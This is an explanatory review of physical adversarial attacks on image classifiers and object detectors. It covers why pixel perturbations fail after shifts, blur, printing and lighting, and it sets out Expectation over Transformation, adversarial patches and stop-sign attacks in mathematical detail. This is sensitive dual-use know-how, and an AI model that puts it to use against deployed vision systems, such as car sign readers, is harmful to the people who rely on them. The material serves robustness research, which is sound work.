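The network learns from objects at many positions and sizes, so the object's contribution, $w \cdot T(x)$, changes little when the view changes. The perturbation's contribution, $w \cdot T(\delta)$, shrinks because the attacker fitted the perturbation to the weights at one exact alignment. Measurements of the two contributions supported this explanation. After a crop or shift, an L-BFGS perturbation had to be about five times as large to fool the network again, and a sign perturbation five to eight times as large. In a linear model, this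 would mean only a fifth to an eighth of the original effect had survived.

The idealized example from earlier, which is again an illustration and not a measurement, shows how so much could be lost. There, changing every value by one grey level to match the sign of its weight moved the score by 5.9. If the picture then shifts sideways by one pixel, each change meets the weight of the neighbouring pixel. The new effect is

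$$5.9 \times \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the signs of neighbouring weights. With $\rho = 0.05$, neighbours share a sign 52.5% of the time, so the pattern looks like fine static, and a one-pixel shift leaves an effect of only 0.3. With $\rho = 0.8$, neighbours share a sign 90% of the time, so the pattern consists of blotches several pixels wide, and 4.7 remains. If the true class leads by 2, both patterns fool the network before the shift, but only the coarse one does afterwards.

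The table extends the calculation to other distortions. These results assume that the correlation falls by the same factor with each additional pixel of horizontal or vertical separation, and that resizing blends neighbouring pixels according to their distance.

| Distortion | Effect of fine pattern | Effect of coarse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.3 | 4.7 |
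| Shift by five pixels | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge again | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Enlarge by a factor of 1.002 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Even the coarse pattern fails after a shift of five pixels, so coarseness only increases the range of views over which an attack works.

A real network has no single list of linear weights that applies to every image. When Luo and colleagues gave a network a perturbation without its photograph, the score was unrelated to the change in score that the perturbation caused when added to the photograph. The linear calculation therefore applies only to small changes around a particular image, and $\rho$ would differ between images and networks.

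### Lost detail and wrong colours

Blur and resizing replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Where the attacker brightened one pixel and darkened the next, the two changes cancel.

A distant camera averages in the same way, because each of its pixels covers a larger area of the object. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculated this loss for decals on vehicle roofs seen from the air. If a decal has $R$ dots along a side of $s$ metres, and one camera pixel covers $g$ metres of ground, then the number of dots across each camera pixel is

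$$\frac{Rg}{s}.$$

On a two-metre decal with 256 dots per side, a camera pixel covering 5.6 cm spans about 7 dots in each direction, so it averages about 50 dots. The whole decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the picture. Any pattern finer than a camera pixel is lost, so the researchers blurred the decal accordingly while optimizing it.

Printing also changes colours. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the median error was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale on which a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid on average. This error is much larger than a perturbation of a few grey levels, but the damage also depends on how the colours change. The differences between neighbouring dots survive if the printer makes a whole region slightly darker, but disappear if it prints two slightly different colours as the same one.

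An attacker doesn't necessarily need unprintable colours. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted the optimizer to colours their printer could reproduce, simulated attacks became more effective against three of six conventional segmentation models, which label every pixel of a scene. The attacks became less effective against two of four detectors and against a segmentation model that takes its class names from a text prompt. So a perturbation may fail because it relies on unprintable colours, even though an equally effective printable one exists.

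Camera noise also changes many pixels. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* compared photographs of the same still scene taken 30 seconds apart under controlled conditions. On average, 78% of the pixels differed between consecutive photographs, and the largest difference was about 75 grey levels. In the linear example, however, random changes of 10 grey levels at every pixel would typically move the score by only 0.15, because they mostly cancel. Yet noise was one of the distortions that destroyed many of Kurakin and colleagues' iterative adversarial examples, so the linear example can't be the full explanation.

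### No margin to lose

Suppose the true class leads by $M$, the perturbation moves the score by $E$, and a distortion preserves a fraction $q$ of that effect without changing the lead. The attack survives if

$$qE > M.$$

An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops when $E$ barely exceeds $M$, so almost any loss of effect restores the correct label. With $E = 5.9$ and $M = 2$, by contrast, the perturbation could lose nearly two thirds of its effect and still work. This helps explain why a one-pixel shift undid most of the barely sufficient attacks that Graese and colleagues made on digits.

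Lack of margin may also explain why enlarging OpenAI's cat picture by a factor of just 1.002 restored its correct label. In the linear example, even the fine pattern keeps about 80% of its effect after the same enlargement. The cat perturbation must therefore have been barely strong enough to change the label, or the network must have responded far less linearly than the example assumes.

Closeness to the decision boundary does not fully explain this, though. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) reports that ordinary adversarial images lie very close to the boundary and move further away when the attacker optimizes them to withstand random noise. But unaltered photographs are also only a few gradient steps from a wrong label, and the number of steps did not distinguish them from adversarial images. Yet random noise rarely changes the label of an unaltered photograph.

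Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that adding noise to an adversarial image tended to raise the score of its true class relative to that of the wrong class, but had no such consistent effect on clean images. Using this pattern, they detected 99% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones. They conjectured that common attacks overfit the perturbation to details of one image. Noise would change those details and so weaken the perturbation, even though the noise itself barely changes a linear score.

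### Why one-step perturbations last longer

Overfitting may also explain why the fast gradient sign method did better than iterative attacks in Kurakin and colleagues' photographs. An iterative attack can add fine corrections each time it recomputes the gradient, and these work only with the exact pixel values already there, whereas the fast method takes a single coarse step. Kurakin and colleagues observed that iterative perturbations did not always use the full budget.

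In the linear example, suppose a one-step attack has an effect of 5.9 and a correlation of 0.8, while an iterative attack doubles the effect to 11.8 but has a correlation of 0.05. The iterative attack is much stronger on the image file, but after a one-pixel shift its effect falls to 0.6, compared with 4.7 for the one-step attack. These numbers are invented, and Kurakin and colleagues did not measure the correlation for either method. But the example shows how an attack can make the network very confident in a wrong label and still fail once the image is photographed, as their preselected iterative examples often did.

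The methods may also differ partly because the destruction rate counts only attacks that worked on the image file. At a budget of 16, the fast method fooled the network on little more than half of the random images that the network normally recognized, presumably those that were easier to fool it on, while the least-likely-class attack fooled it on nearly all of them. Preselecting for high confidence would have left the fast method with still easier images, which fits its lower destruction rate on the preselected images.

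### Brightness, shadows, glare and coloured light

Adding the same amount to every pixel brightens a picture but leaves the attacker's perturbation unchanged, without moving or blurring it. The added brightness has little effect on the score because positive and negative weights largely cancel. With the fine pattern in the example, adding 20 grey levels everywhere typically moves the score by about 0.3. Changing the contrast multiplies the true class's lead and the perturbation's effect by the same factor, so in the simplest linear model the label stays the same.

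Real networks also tolerate brightness changes well. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was 96.3% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 94.9% when they changed the brightness and to 72.7% when they blurred the images.

The argument fails when pixels reach the limit of their range. Making an image 50% brighter pushes every value above 170 to the maximum of 255, which erases any perturbation there. Doubling the brightness does the same to every value above 127. This could be why Gurbaxani and Mishra's altered image of a Labrador was still classified as a "tennis ball" at 50% extra brightness but not at 100%.

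Shadows, glare and coloured light are different because they don't affect every value equally:

- A shadow weakens the perturbation only where it falls. If it covers the whole perturbation and cuts the light there to a quarter, an effect of 5.9 falls to about 1.5. The attack then fails if the true class still has its lead of 2 from parts of the object in full light.
- Glare can push a patch of the picture to pure white, which removes the perturbation there along with the object's own detail.
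- Coloured light changes the red, green and blue values by different factors, which upsets a perturbation that depends on the balance between them.

The evidence on coloured light is indirect. *TRAP* (2026), which describes patches meant to mislead robot-control models, reports that a patch optimized only on a computer generally fails once printed, because the printer, camera and ambient light distort it. The researchers photographed a printed colour chart and trained a small network to predict the distortion, which brought the simulated patch closer to the real one. The network predicts only the combined distortion, so it doesn't show how much came from the light.

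Changes in lighting also can't easily imitate a pixel-by-pixel perturbation. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) altered computer-generated pictures of objects one pixel at a time, then tried to recreate the results by changing the lighting, the material and the direction each part of the surface faced. They found this almost impossible, though they said a better optimizer might succeed. One reason was that a physical change alters many pixels together, which also makes an ordinary change of light unlikely to cancel a fine perturbation exactly.

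### Are adversarial perturbations mostly fine detail?

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. If attacks fail mainly because detail is lost, the perturbations that fail should get most of their effect from high frequencies.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial perturbations depend on fine detail. Yin and colleagues removed everything but high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving detail that people could hardly see, and a network trained on these images reached more than 50% accuracy. Fine detail therefore helps networks recognize objects, which gives an attacker a reason to change it. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered adversarial images and gradually restored the higher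 frequencies. The accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 rose to about 40% as the objects became clearer, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation returned.

For transformers, however, Chen and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies alone did much of the damage. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They looked like fine noise only in comparison with natural photographs, which are mostly low-frequency. Perturbations for a network trained on attacked images were also mostly low-frequency.

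The dataset appears to matter too. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues' *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that attacks on ordinary networks favoured high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of it. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also reports greater vulnerability to low frequencies on Tiny ImageNet. But Chen and colleagues reported the same pattern for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. They filtered finished adversarial images, whereas Maiya and colleagues analysed gradients and restricted attacks to chosen frequencies, so the two groups were not measuring quite the same thing.

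Maiya and colleagues also criticized the argument that perturbations must be high-frequency because blur and JPEG compression remove them. Removing low frequencies instead, as a comparison, isn't possible because that also removes most of what identifies the object. They added that low-frequency perturbations can be invisible to people on larger images, so a perturbation that is hard to see isn't necessarily high-frequency.

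Recent results on larger models suggest the same. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that perturbations for an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than those for its CIFAR-10 counterpart. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), researchers attacked vision-language models using PGD with a budget of 8 grey levels, and confined the perturbation to either low or high frequencies. The two versions differed by at most four percentage points on both measures of success.

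An attacker can also choose low frequencies deliberately. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that a Carlini and Wagner search restricted to low frequencies still finds perturbations close to the smallest possible. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that leading ImageNet defences were about as vulnerable to such perturbations as undefended models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed code from which a generative model produces an image, rather than the pixels, so its perturbations are mostly low-frequency.

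Loss of fine detail is therefore a good explanation for why some attacks fail, but not all adversarial examples depend on fine detail. The tests used image files, so they don't show that low-frequency perturbations survive being photographed. Printing can still change their colours, and a large enough shift can misalign them.

### Accumulation or recognition?

*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), co-written by Lu and Sibai, who had worked on the sceptical stop-sign study, conjectures more broadly that tiny perturbations work through "numerical accumulation", the adding up of many small changes, which is easily disrupted. It suggests that obvious perturbations work because the network recognizes them as patterns, which makes them more robust.

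Their evidence came from attacks on the detector Faster R-CNN. They computed a separate small perturbation for each of ten images, and the detector missed the object in all ten. It found all ten objects after they halved the resolution and enlarged the images again, or smoothed away fine detail. They also computed large perturbations to work across many views of a stop sign. With these, the detector found the sign in only 12 of 260 images. Changing the resolution raised that number only to 27, and smoothing raised it to 19. The small perturbations failed to fool another detector, YOLO, while the large ones fooled it about half the time.

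This fits the conjecture, but the two sets of perturbations differed in more than size. The attacker had optimized the large ones over many distances and angles, which would favour coarse patterns whether or not the network "recognized" them. In the linear example, both the coarse and the fine pattern work by adding up small effects, and the coarse one survives a one-pixel shift without any recognition.

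Other experiments also make the distinction less clear. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled training images showed that small perturbations can contain patterns that networks recognize, even if people don't. Crawford and colleagues' results fit the conjecture better, because the perturbations peculiar to one network were more common at small budgets and rarely survived distortion. But that suggests a gradual change with size rather than two separate mechanisms. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step perturbations fall in between, since at a budget of 16 they look like slight noise but mostly survived being photographed.

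## Can an attacker plan for the distortions in advance?

An attacker who expects the camera to move can fit the perturbation to many views at once. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) introduced the standard method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimizes a perturbation for its average effect over randomly sampled distortions.

The method began as OpenAI's reply to Lu and colleagues' stop-sign study. Athalye explains in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* that the researchers first reproduced the fragility, then wondered whether a determined attacker could overcome it.

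### Averaging over random distortions

An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of a wrong class $t$ for one image file. EOT raises the average log probability of that class over many distorted copies:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\big[\log p(t\,|\,T_\theta(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The distribution $D$ describes which distortions the attacker wants the perturbation to withstand and how likely each one is. For rotation, it might include every angle from −45° to 45° with equal probability.

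Nobody can test every angle, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a random sample of $n$ distortions gives a usable estimate:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(t\,|\,T_\theta(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \log p(t\,|\,T_{\theta_j}(x')).$$

The rest is projected gradient descent, except that the attacker draws $n$ new distortions at each step.

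Athalye and Sutskever showed why the distortions should be random. They tried to make Inception v3 label a tabby cat as an oil filter at every magnification from 1 to 5, with a perturbation budget of about 13 grey levels. Ordinary PGD worked only at the original size. Optimizing for magnifications of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 worked at those five sizes but not between them. EOT drew magnifications at random from the whole range and worked throughout. With five fixed magnifications, the optimizer could presumably make fine corrections that depended on exact alignment. When the magnifications keep changing, the next step does little to reinforce a correction that helps at only one of them.

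Athalye made OpenAI's robust cat with the same technique. Unlike the ordinary adversarial cat, it stayed adversarial at all the intended scales, although the attack changed only the pixels showing the cat. Adding random rotations, shifts and other distortions to the optimization produced an image that withstood those too. Athalye and Sutskever also printed their adversarial images and viewed them through a phone camera from several distances and angles. The attack still worked, but they published a video of this test without a success rate.

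### From flat pictures to solid objects

In 2018, Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok published an expanded version of the paper that applied EOT to three-dimensional objects. Here the attacker controls the object's texture, the coloured image wrapped around its surface, but the network receives a picture of the object from some viewpoint. The attacker therefore needs to know how each part of the texture affects the picture.

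For a fixed pose, camera and light, each pixel shows either the background or a weighted mixture of texture colours. The rendered picture is therefore a linear function of the texture $x$:

$$T_\theta(x) = M_\theta x + b_\theta.$$

The matrix $M_\theta$ records how strongly each texture value contributes to each pixel, and the vector $b_\theta$ holds the background. Turning the object changes both, but the formula stays linear in $x$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the picture's pixels, then $M_\theta^{\mathsf T} g$ is the gradient with respect to the texture. Texture on the hidden side of the object gets a gradient of zero for that view.

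A limit on changes to the texture file would be a poor guide to what people see, because a viewer may see one part of the texture enlarged and another not at all. Athalye and colleagues therefore limited the expected perceived distance,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\big[d(T_\theta(x'),\,T_\theta(x))\big] \le \epsilon,$$

which compares the altered and unaltered objects under the same distortion and averages the difference over all distortions. For $d$ they used the L2 distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. In practice, they turned the limit into a penalty and solved

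$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\Big[\log p(t\,|\,T_\theta(x')) - \lambda\,\|\mathrm{LAB}(T_\theta(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(T_\theta(x))\|_2\Big].$$

A larger $\lambda$ produces a fainter pattern and a less reliable attack. The same sampled views serve to estimate both terms.

The table shows the ranges from which they drew distortions in three experiments. Colours are on the 0-to-1 scale, and camera distance and object shifts are in the units of the 3D scene.

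| Distortion | Flat images | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | ±22.5° | Any | Any |
| Shift | Anywhere in the frame | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| Brightness, added | ±0.05 | None | ±0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | None | None | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | None | None | ±0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | None | None | 0.7 to 1.3 |
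| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | None | 0 to 0.1 |

The two experiments with objects also varied the background colour. The extra distortions in the last column simulate the effects of the printer, the camera and the lighting. They cover a wide range of overall brightness and some coloured light, but not shadows or glare on part of the object. The farthest camera position is only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest.

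### How often the attacks worked

All three experiments targeted Inception v3. For 1,000 flat images, an average of 96.4% of the sampled distortions produced the target label. For 200 simulated objects, the average was 83.4%, and the attack worked much less often on a long tail of objects.

Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with textures designed to make the network classify the turtle as a rifle and the baseball as espresso. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down.

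| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

When the network didn't output the target label, it often output a related one. After "rifle", its most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". For the baseball, they included "coffee" and "bakery".

These results show that an example can be built to stay adversarial under many viewing conditions, a question Lu and colleagues had left open. Even a majority vote over all 100 photographs would have labelled the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso. Voting over frames from a real camera might work better or worse, because failures in neighbouring frames may cluster. Two objects are also too few to show how often the attack would work on others, and the photographers chose the viewpoints informally instead of sampling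 them.

Jan, Messou and colleagues ran a larger test in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019). They attacked 102 ImageNet pictures, each time targeting the class that Inception v3 rated least likely, then printed the results and photographed them from the front. All the attacks succeeded on every image file. On photographs of the pictures altered with the basic iterative method, the network never gave the target label and gave the correct one for 69%. With EOT at the same perturbation budget, it gave the target label for 78% and the correct one for only 3%.

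Jan and colleagues also allowed the iterative method to make perturbations more than twice as large. The network then classified 1% of the photographs as the target and still classified about 45% correctly. In this test, allowing for the distortions helped the attack far more than enlarging the perturbation.

### EOT still needs gradients

An EOT attack doesn't depend on one exact view, but the attacker still needs access to a model. Each sampled gradient combines how the network's output depends on the distorted picture with how the distorted picture depends on the original. Computing the first requires the network's weights. Computing the second requires a distortion that the attacker can differentiate, such as a rotation in software or the matrix $M_\theta$. EOT is therefore a white-box attack, and the turtle's texture was made with full access to Inception v3.

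An attacker can estimate the gradients by querying the model instead of computing them directly, but this takes many queries. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) combined EOT with the random-pattern gradient estimates described earlier to make ten ImageNet pictures keep a chosen wrong label under rotations of up to 30° either way. The finished images kept that label in 95.7% of random rotations, but each took an average of 3.78 million queries. An attack on a single fixed view had taken 24,780 queries, with half the perturbation budget. At ten queries per second, the rotation attack would take more than four days per picture.

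Transfer from a substitute model takes less effort but is less precise. When Jan and colleagues tested their photographs of EOT images on three other networks, the target label appeared for 45% of pictures on Xception, 21% on MobileNet and 17% on ResNet. The correct label came first for only 6% to 11%, which suggests that the printed images transferred well as untargeted attacks. But they report no results for those networks on unaltered prints, so some of the errors may not be due to the attack.

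Later researchers adapted EOT to object detectors and to defences that randomly distort the input.

### The price of covering more views

A perturbation that must work in many views cannot be ideal for any one of them. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger perturbation. Withstanding rotations of up to 30° requires a smaller perturbation than withstanding rotation, shifts and rescaling together, and solid objects generally require larger perturbations than flat pictures.

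The linear example shows why planning for many views weakens the attack in each one. In a single view, a change of one grey level per value moves the score by 5.9. Suppose the perturbation has to work in $K$ views, and each value is multiplied by an unrelated weight in each view, positive in some and negative in others. The attacker can then move the average score most by changing each value in the direction that helps in most views.

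With 100 views, the majority at a typical value is only about 54 to 46. In any one view, the perturbation therefore pushes the score the right way at about 54% of the values and the wrong way at about 46%, which leaves 8% of the original effect. In general, the difference between the numbers of positive and negative weights averages about $\sqrt{2K/\pi}$, so the effect in each view shrinks to

$$5.9 \times \frac{\sqrt{2K/\pi}}{K} = 5.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi K}}.$$

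| Unrelated views | Effect in each view | Increase in budget needed to restore 5.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | None |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 times |
| 100 | 0.47 | 12.5 times |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 40 times |

The first row is exact, and the others use the formula. The pixel change needed grows with the square root of the number of views, so covering four times as many views only doubles it. Restoring the full effect over 100 views takes 12.5 grey levels, still below the 16 that Kurakin and colleagues considered slight noise. If the attacker only has to overcome a lead of 2 for the true class, about 4.3 grey levels are enough.

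Real views are related, so the attacker needs a smaller budget than if they were unrelated. A slight turn or a small step back moves each part of the pattern only a short distance, so a coarse pattern still meets similar weights. The network has also learned to respond similarly to an object from different angles, so a pattern that resembles a real feature of the target class may work from many of them. Suppose that a fifth of the values met weights of the same sign in all 100 views, while the rest were unrelated as before. The effect in each view would then be 1.6 instead of 0.47, and restoring the full effect would take 3.8 times the budget. Adding more views could never raise this multiple above five.

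Solid objects also make the attacker's task easier, because views from opposite sides show different parts of the texture, and the attacker can paint each side separately. Conflicts arise where views overlap. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that gradients from overlapping views sometimes point in similar directions and sometimes in opposing ones, which partly or completely cancel.

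In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye altered a photograph of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it guacamole. The first attack, designed for a single fixed view, allowed changes of up to 2 grey levels and took 100 steps, but it failed when the picture was turned by 22.5°. To withstand any rotation up to 45° either way, Athalye allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels and took 300 steps, averaging over ten random rotations at each, which required 3,000 gradients instead of 100. Athalye chose both limits in advance, and both attacks ended with "guacamole" at about 99% probability or higher, so the example doesn't show that the limit had to be four times as large.

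Xu and colleagues object that EOT and similar methods need such large perturbations that many researchers drop the size limit and produce conspicuous patterns. Their own attack worked on printed images with a budget of only 4 grey levels. Instead of simulating distortions, at every step they printed the current images, photographed them with a phone and computed the loss from the photographs. Printing and photographing have no gradient that can be computed, so they calculated the gradient as if the photograph were identical to the file. This works fairly well because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph.

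The experiment took 113 printouts. The perturbations suited one printer, one phone and a roughly frontal view. The network still recognized three of the six pictures when it received the digital files directly. Xu and colleagues kept the perturbation faint by covering a narrow range of conditions, which is consistent with the trade-off described above.

### A patch with no limit on visibility

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can avoid much of this difficulty. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced part of the picture with a printed sticker that was allowed to look like anything. The sticker does not have to be computed for a particular photograph, so an attacker can print it without knowing what else will be in the scene.

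They used a variant of EOT. Let $A(p,x,l,\theta)$ be the picture that results from distorting the patch $p$ by $\theta$ and pasting it into photograph $x$ at location $l$. The attacker solves

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,\theta}\big[\log p(t\,|\,A(p,x,l,\theta))\big].$$

Brown and colleagues optimized one patch against five ImageNet networks at once, again using the networks' gradients, and averaged over photographs and locations as well as rotations and sizes. In their demonstration, VGG16, one of the five, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When they put a sticker designed to be classified as a toaster beside the banana, the network's label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

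Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because classifiers train on photographs that may contain several objects but have only one label. The network therefore learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, worked much less well. Their explanation led them to expect that a detector, which labels each object separately, would label the patch a toaster and still find the banana.

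The attack also worked across models to some extent. In one test, the researchers optimized a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. Disguising a patch as a tie-dye peace sign did not weaken it much. However, a patch had to be much larger to reliably produce a chosen label on any photograph than to fool a network about one known image. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app whose model they had not used, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

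A visible sticker would fail a careful human inspection, but many systems run without anyone checking each image, and Brown and colleagues point out that people who do notice the sticker may take it for art. Most tests of defences allow each pixel to change by only a few grey levels. Patches exceed that limit, so passing those tests does not show that a model resists patches.

### What the sampled distortions leave out

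EOT can fail outright if the budget is too small or the range of distortions too wide. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of a distortion that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no perturbation could survive. More often, the attack works under the conditions the attacker sampled but isn't guaranteed to work under others. Brown and colleagues, for example, advise anyone who prints their toaster patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

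Simulated distortions can also be poor copies of real ones. In Jan and colleagues' test, EOT's success rate was 78% when the page faced the camera but 33% when they turned it by 45°, although the attack had sampled rotations up to that angle. It had sampled these rotations, along with rescaling and shifts, on a flat image. Turning a page away from the camera also foreshortens it, which squeezes the pattern into fewer camera pixels.

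Printing and photographing also cause errors. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in commercial 3D printing. They overcame these by including random colour changes in the sampled distortions, but thought that a better printer or a more exact model of its colours would have allowed a fainter pattern. For flat pictures, EOT's success rate rose from 78% to 91% when Jan and colleagues switched from an inkjet to a higher-resolution laser printer.

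Jan and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the printer and camera, using 200 pictures and photographs of their prints. They passed each picture through this network before running EOT, reasoning that printing and photographing change a picture most the first time. This raised the success rate on the original printer to 91% from the front and 62% at 45°. It is unclear how much of the gain came from accurate imitation, because starting from real photographs gave only 84%. The researchers suspected that the imitated photographs were easier to attack because they had lost some of the original object's features.

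*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* describes an attack that projects the pattern onto the object instead of printing it. A camera films the result, and the attack uses the footage to update the pattern, so the optimization includes the actual colours, light and camera noise. However, the attacker needs a projector with a clear line of sight to an object that stays still.

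Lighting is harder to simulate than position. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work on vehicle camouflage for using simulators that ignored or oversimplified changes in lighting. Their method reconstructs the vehicle from photographs and separates its surface colour from the light falling on it, so the attack can optimize the same paint under different lighting.

They also object to the average itself, because an attack can have a good average and still always fail in some views. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 99% in nine views and 1% in the tenth, while another gives it 60% in all ten. The average log probability is −0.47 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so EOT would choose the first, even though only the second produces the target label in every view.

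In Lou and colleagues' tests, three attacks based on EOT failed at similar combinations of camera angles, regardless of the pattern. They attribute this to the shape of the vehicle and to the parts that the camouflage does not cover. Their method keeps a running score $s_i$ of how badly the attack does under each set of conditions $i$, and samples those conditions with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

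A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the sampling on the conditions where the attack is weakest, but only among those the attacker thought to simulate.

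## Can a real object fool a detector from a moving car?

The turtle and the toaster sticker fooled classifiers, but the original dispute was about object detectors in cars. Several groups built altered stop signs between mid-2017 and mid-2018, but the early ones also targeted classifiers, so they did not settle the dispute.

### Signs that fooled a classifier

Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues attacked two small networks that read road signs. Their method, RP2, short for Robust Physical Perturbations, resembles EOT, but it averages over real photographs of a sign as well as simulated changes. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the attacker solves

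$$\min_\delta \; \lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[J(x_i + T_i(M\delta),\,t)\big].$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the pattern off the background and can give it the shape of stickers. The function $T_i$ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in photograph $x_i$. NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colours that the printer can't reproduce, and $J$ is the loss for the target label $t$. The researchers decided where to put the stickers by first letting the attack change the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, and seeing where the changes concentrated.

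They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60° to one side. They also filmed some of the signs with a phone from a car approaching at up to 32 km/h, and tested every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, which for the stop signs was a speed limit.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
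|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign, poster | LISA-CNN | 73.3% | Not reported |

LISA-CNN classified the unaltered signs correctly every time. But the researchers first cropped each picture to the sign by hand, so neither classifier had to find the sign.

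### The case that detectors are different

Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017). Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates, because the researchers thought the result too clear to need statistics.

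The test showed that a standard detector could still detect these particular signs. It was much weaker evidence about detectors in general, because Eykholt's group had computed the patterns for two small classifiers. Lu and colleagues were in effect testing whether the patterns transferred to a different kind of network with different training data. An attack designed for the detector might still work even if these patterns didn't transfer, so they also needed to argue that such an attack would be hard to build.

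Lu and colleagues began their argument with the cropping. A sign grows in the picture as a car approaches, and looks narrower from the side. Cropping the picture tightly to the sign and stretching the crop to a standard size largely removes both changes, apart from some lost detail. The classifier may therefore have received nearly the same image from every position. The image was also only 32 by 32 pixels, and they suspected that an attacker would need to change fewer pixels to confuse a network at such a low resolution.

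Detectors draw their boxes much less precisely. A common test counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. By that standard, a box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still count as correct. The pattern may therefore appear in a different place within the box each time. A detector may also use the sign's surroundings, which the tight crops had removed.

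Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern could reliably fool a detector only if it still worked under a wide range of parametric distortions, including changes in scale, viewing angle, lighting and the position of the box.

Lu and colleagues also found it puzzling that any pattern could keep working across so many distances and angles. Classifiers are accurate on new photographs, so the images they misread must be a tiny share of all realistic images, perhaps forming thin "bubbles" or "tubes" among the others. A pattern that works over a range of distances and two viewing angles needs a continuous three-dimensional "sheet" of misread images. One possible reason a network's errors would line up with the camera's position in this way is that networks learn from many views of each object, which could give their errors a similar structure. Lu and colleagues could not rule this out, but they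 thought it simpler to suppose that tight cropping had removed most of the effect of viewpoint.

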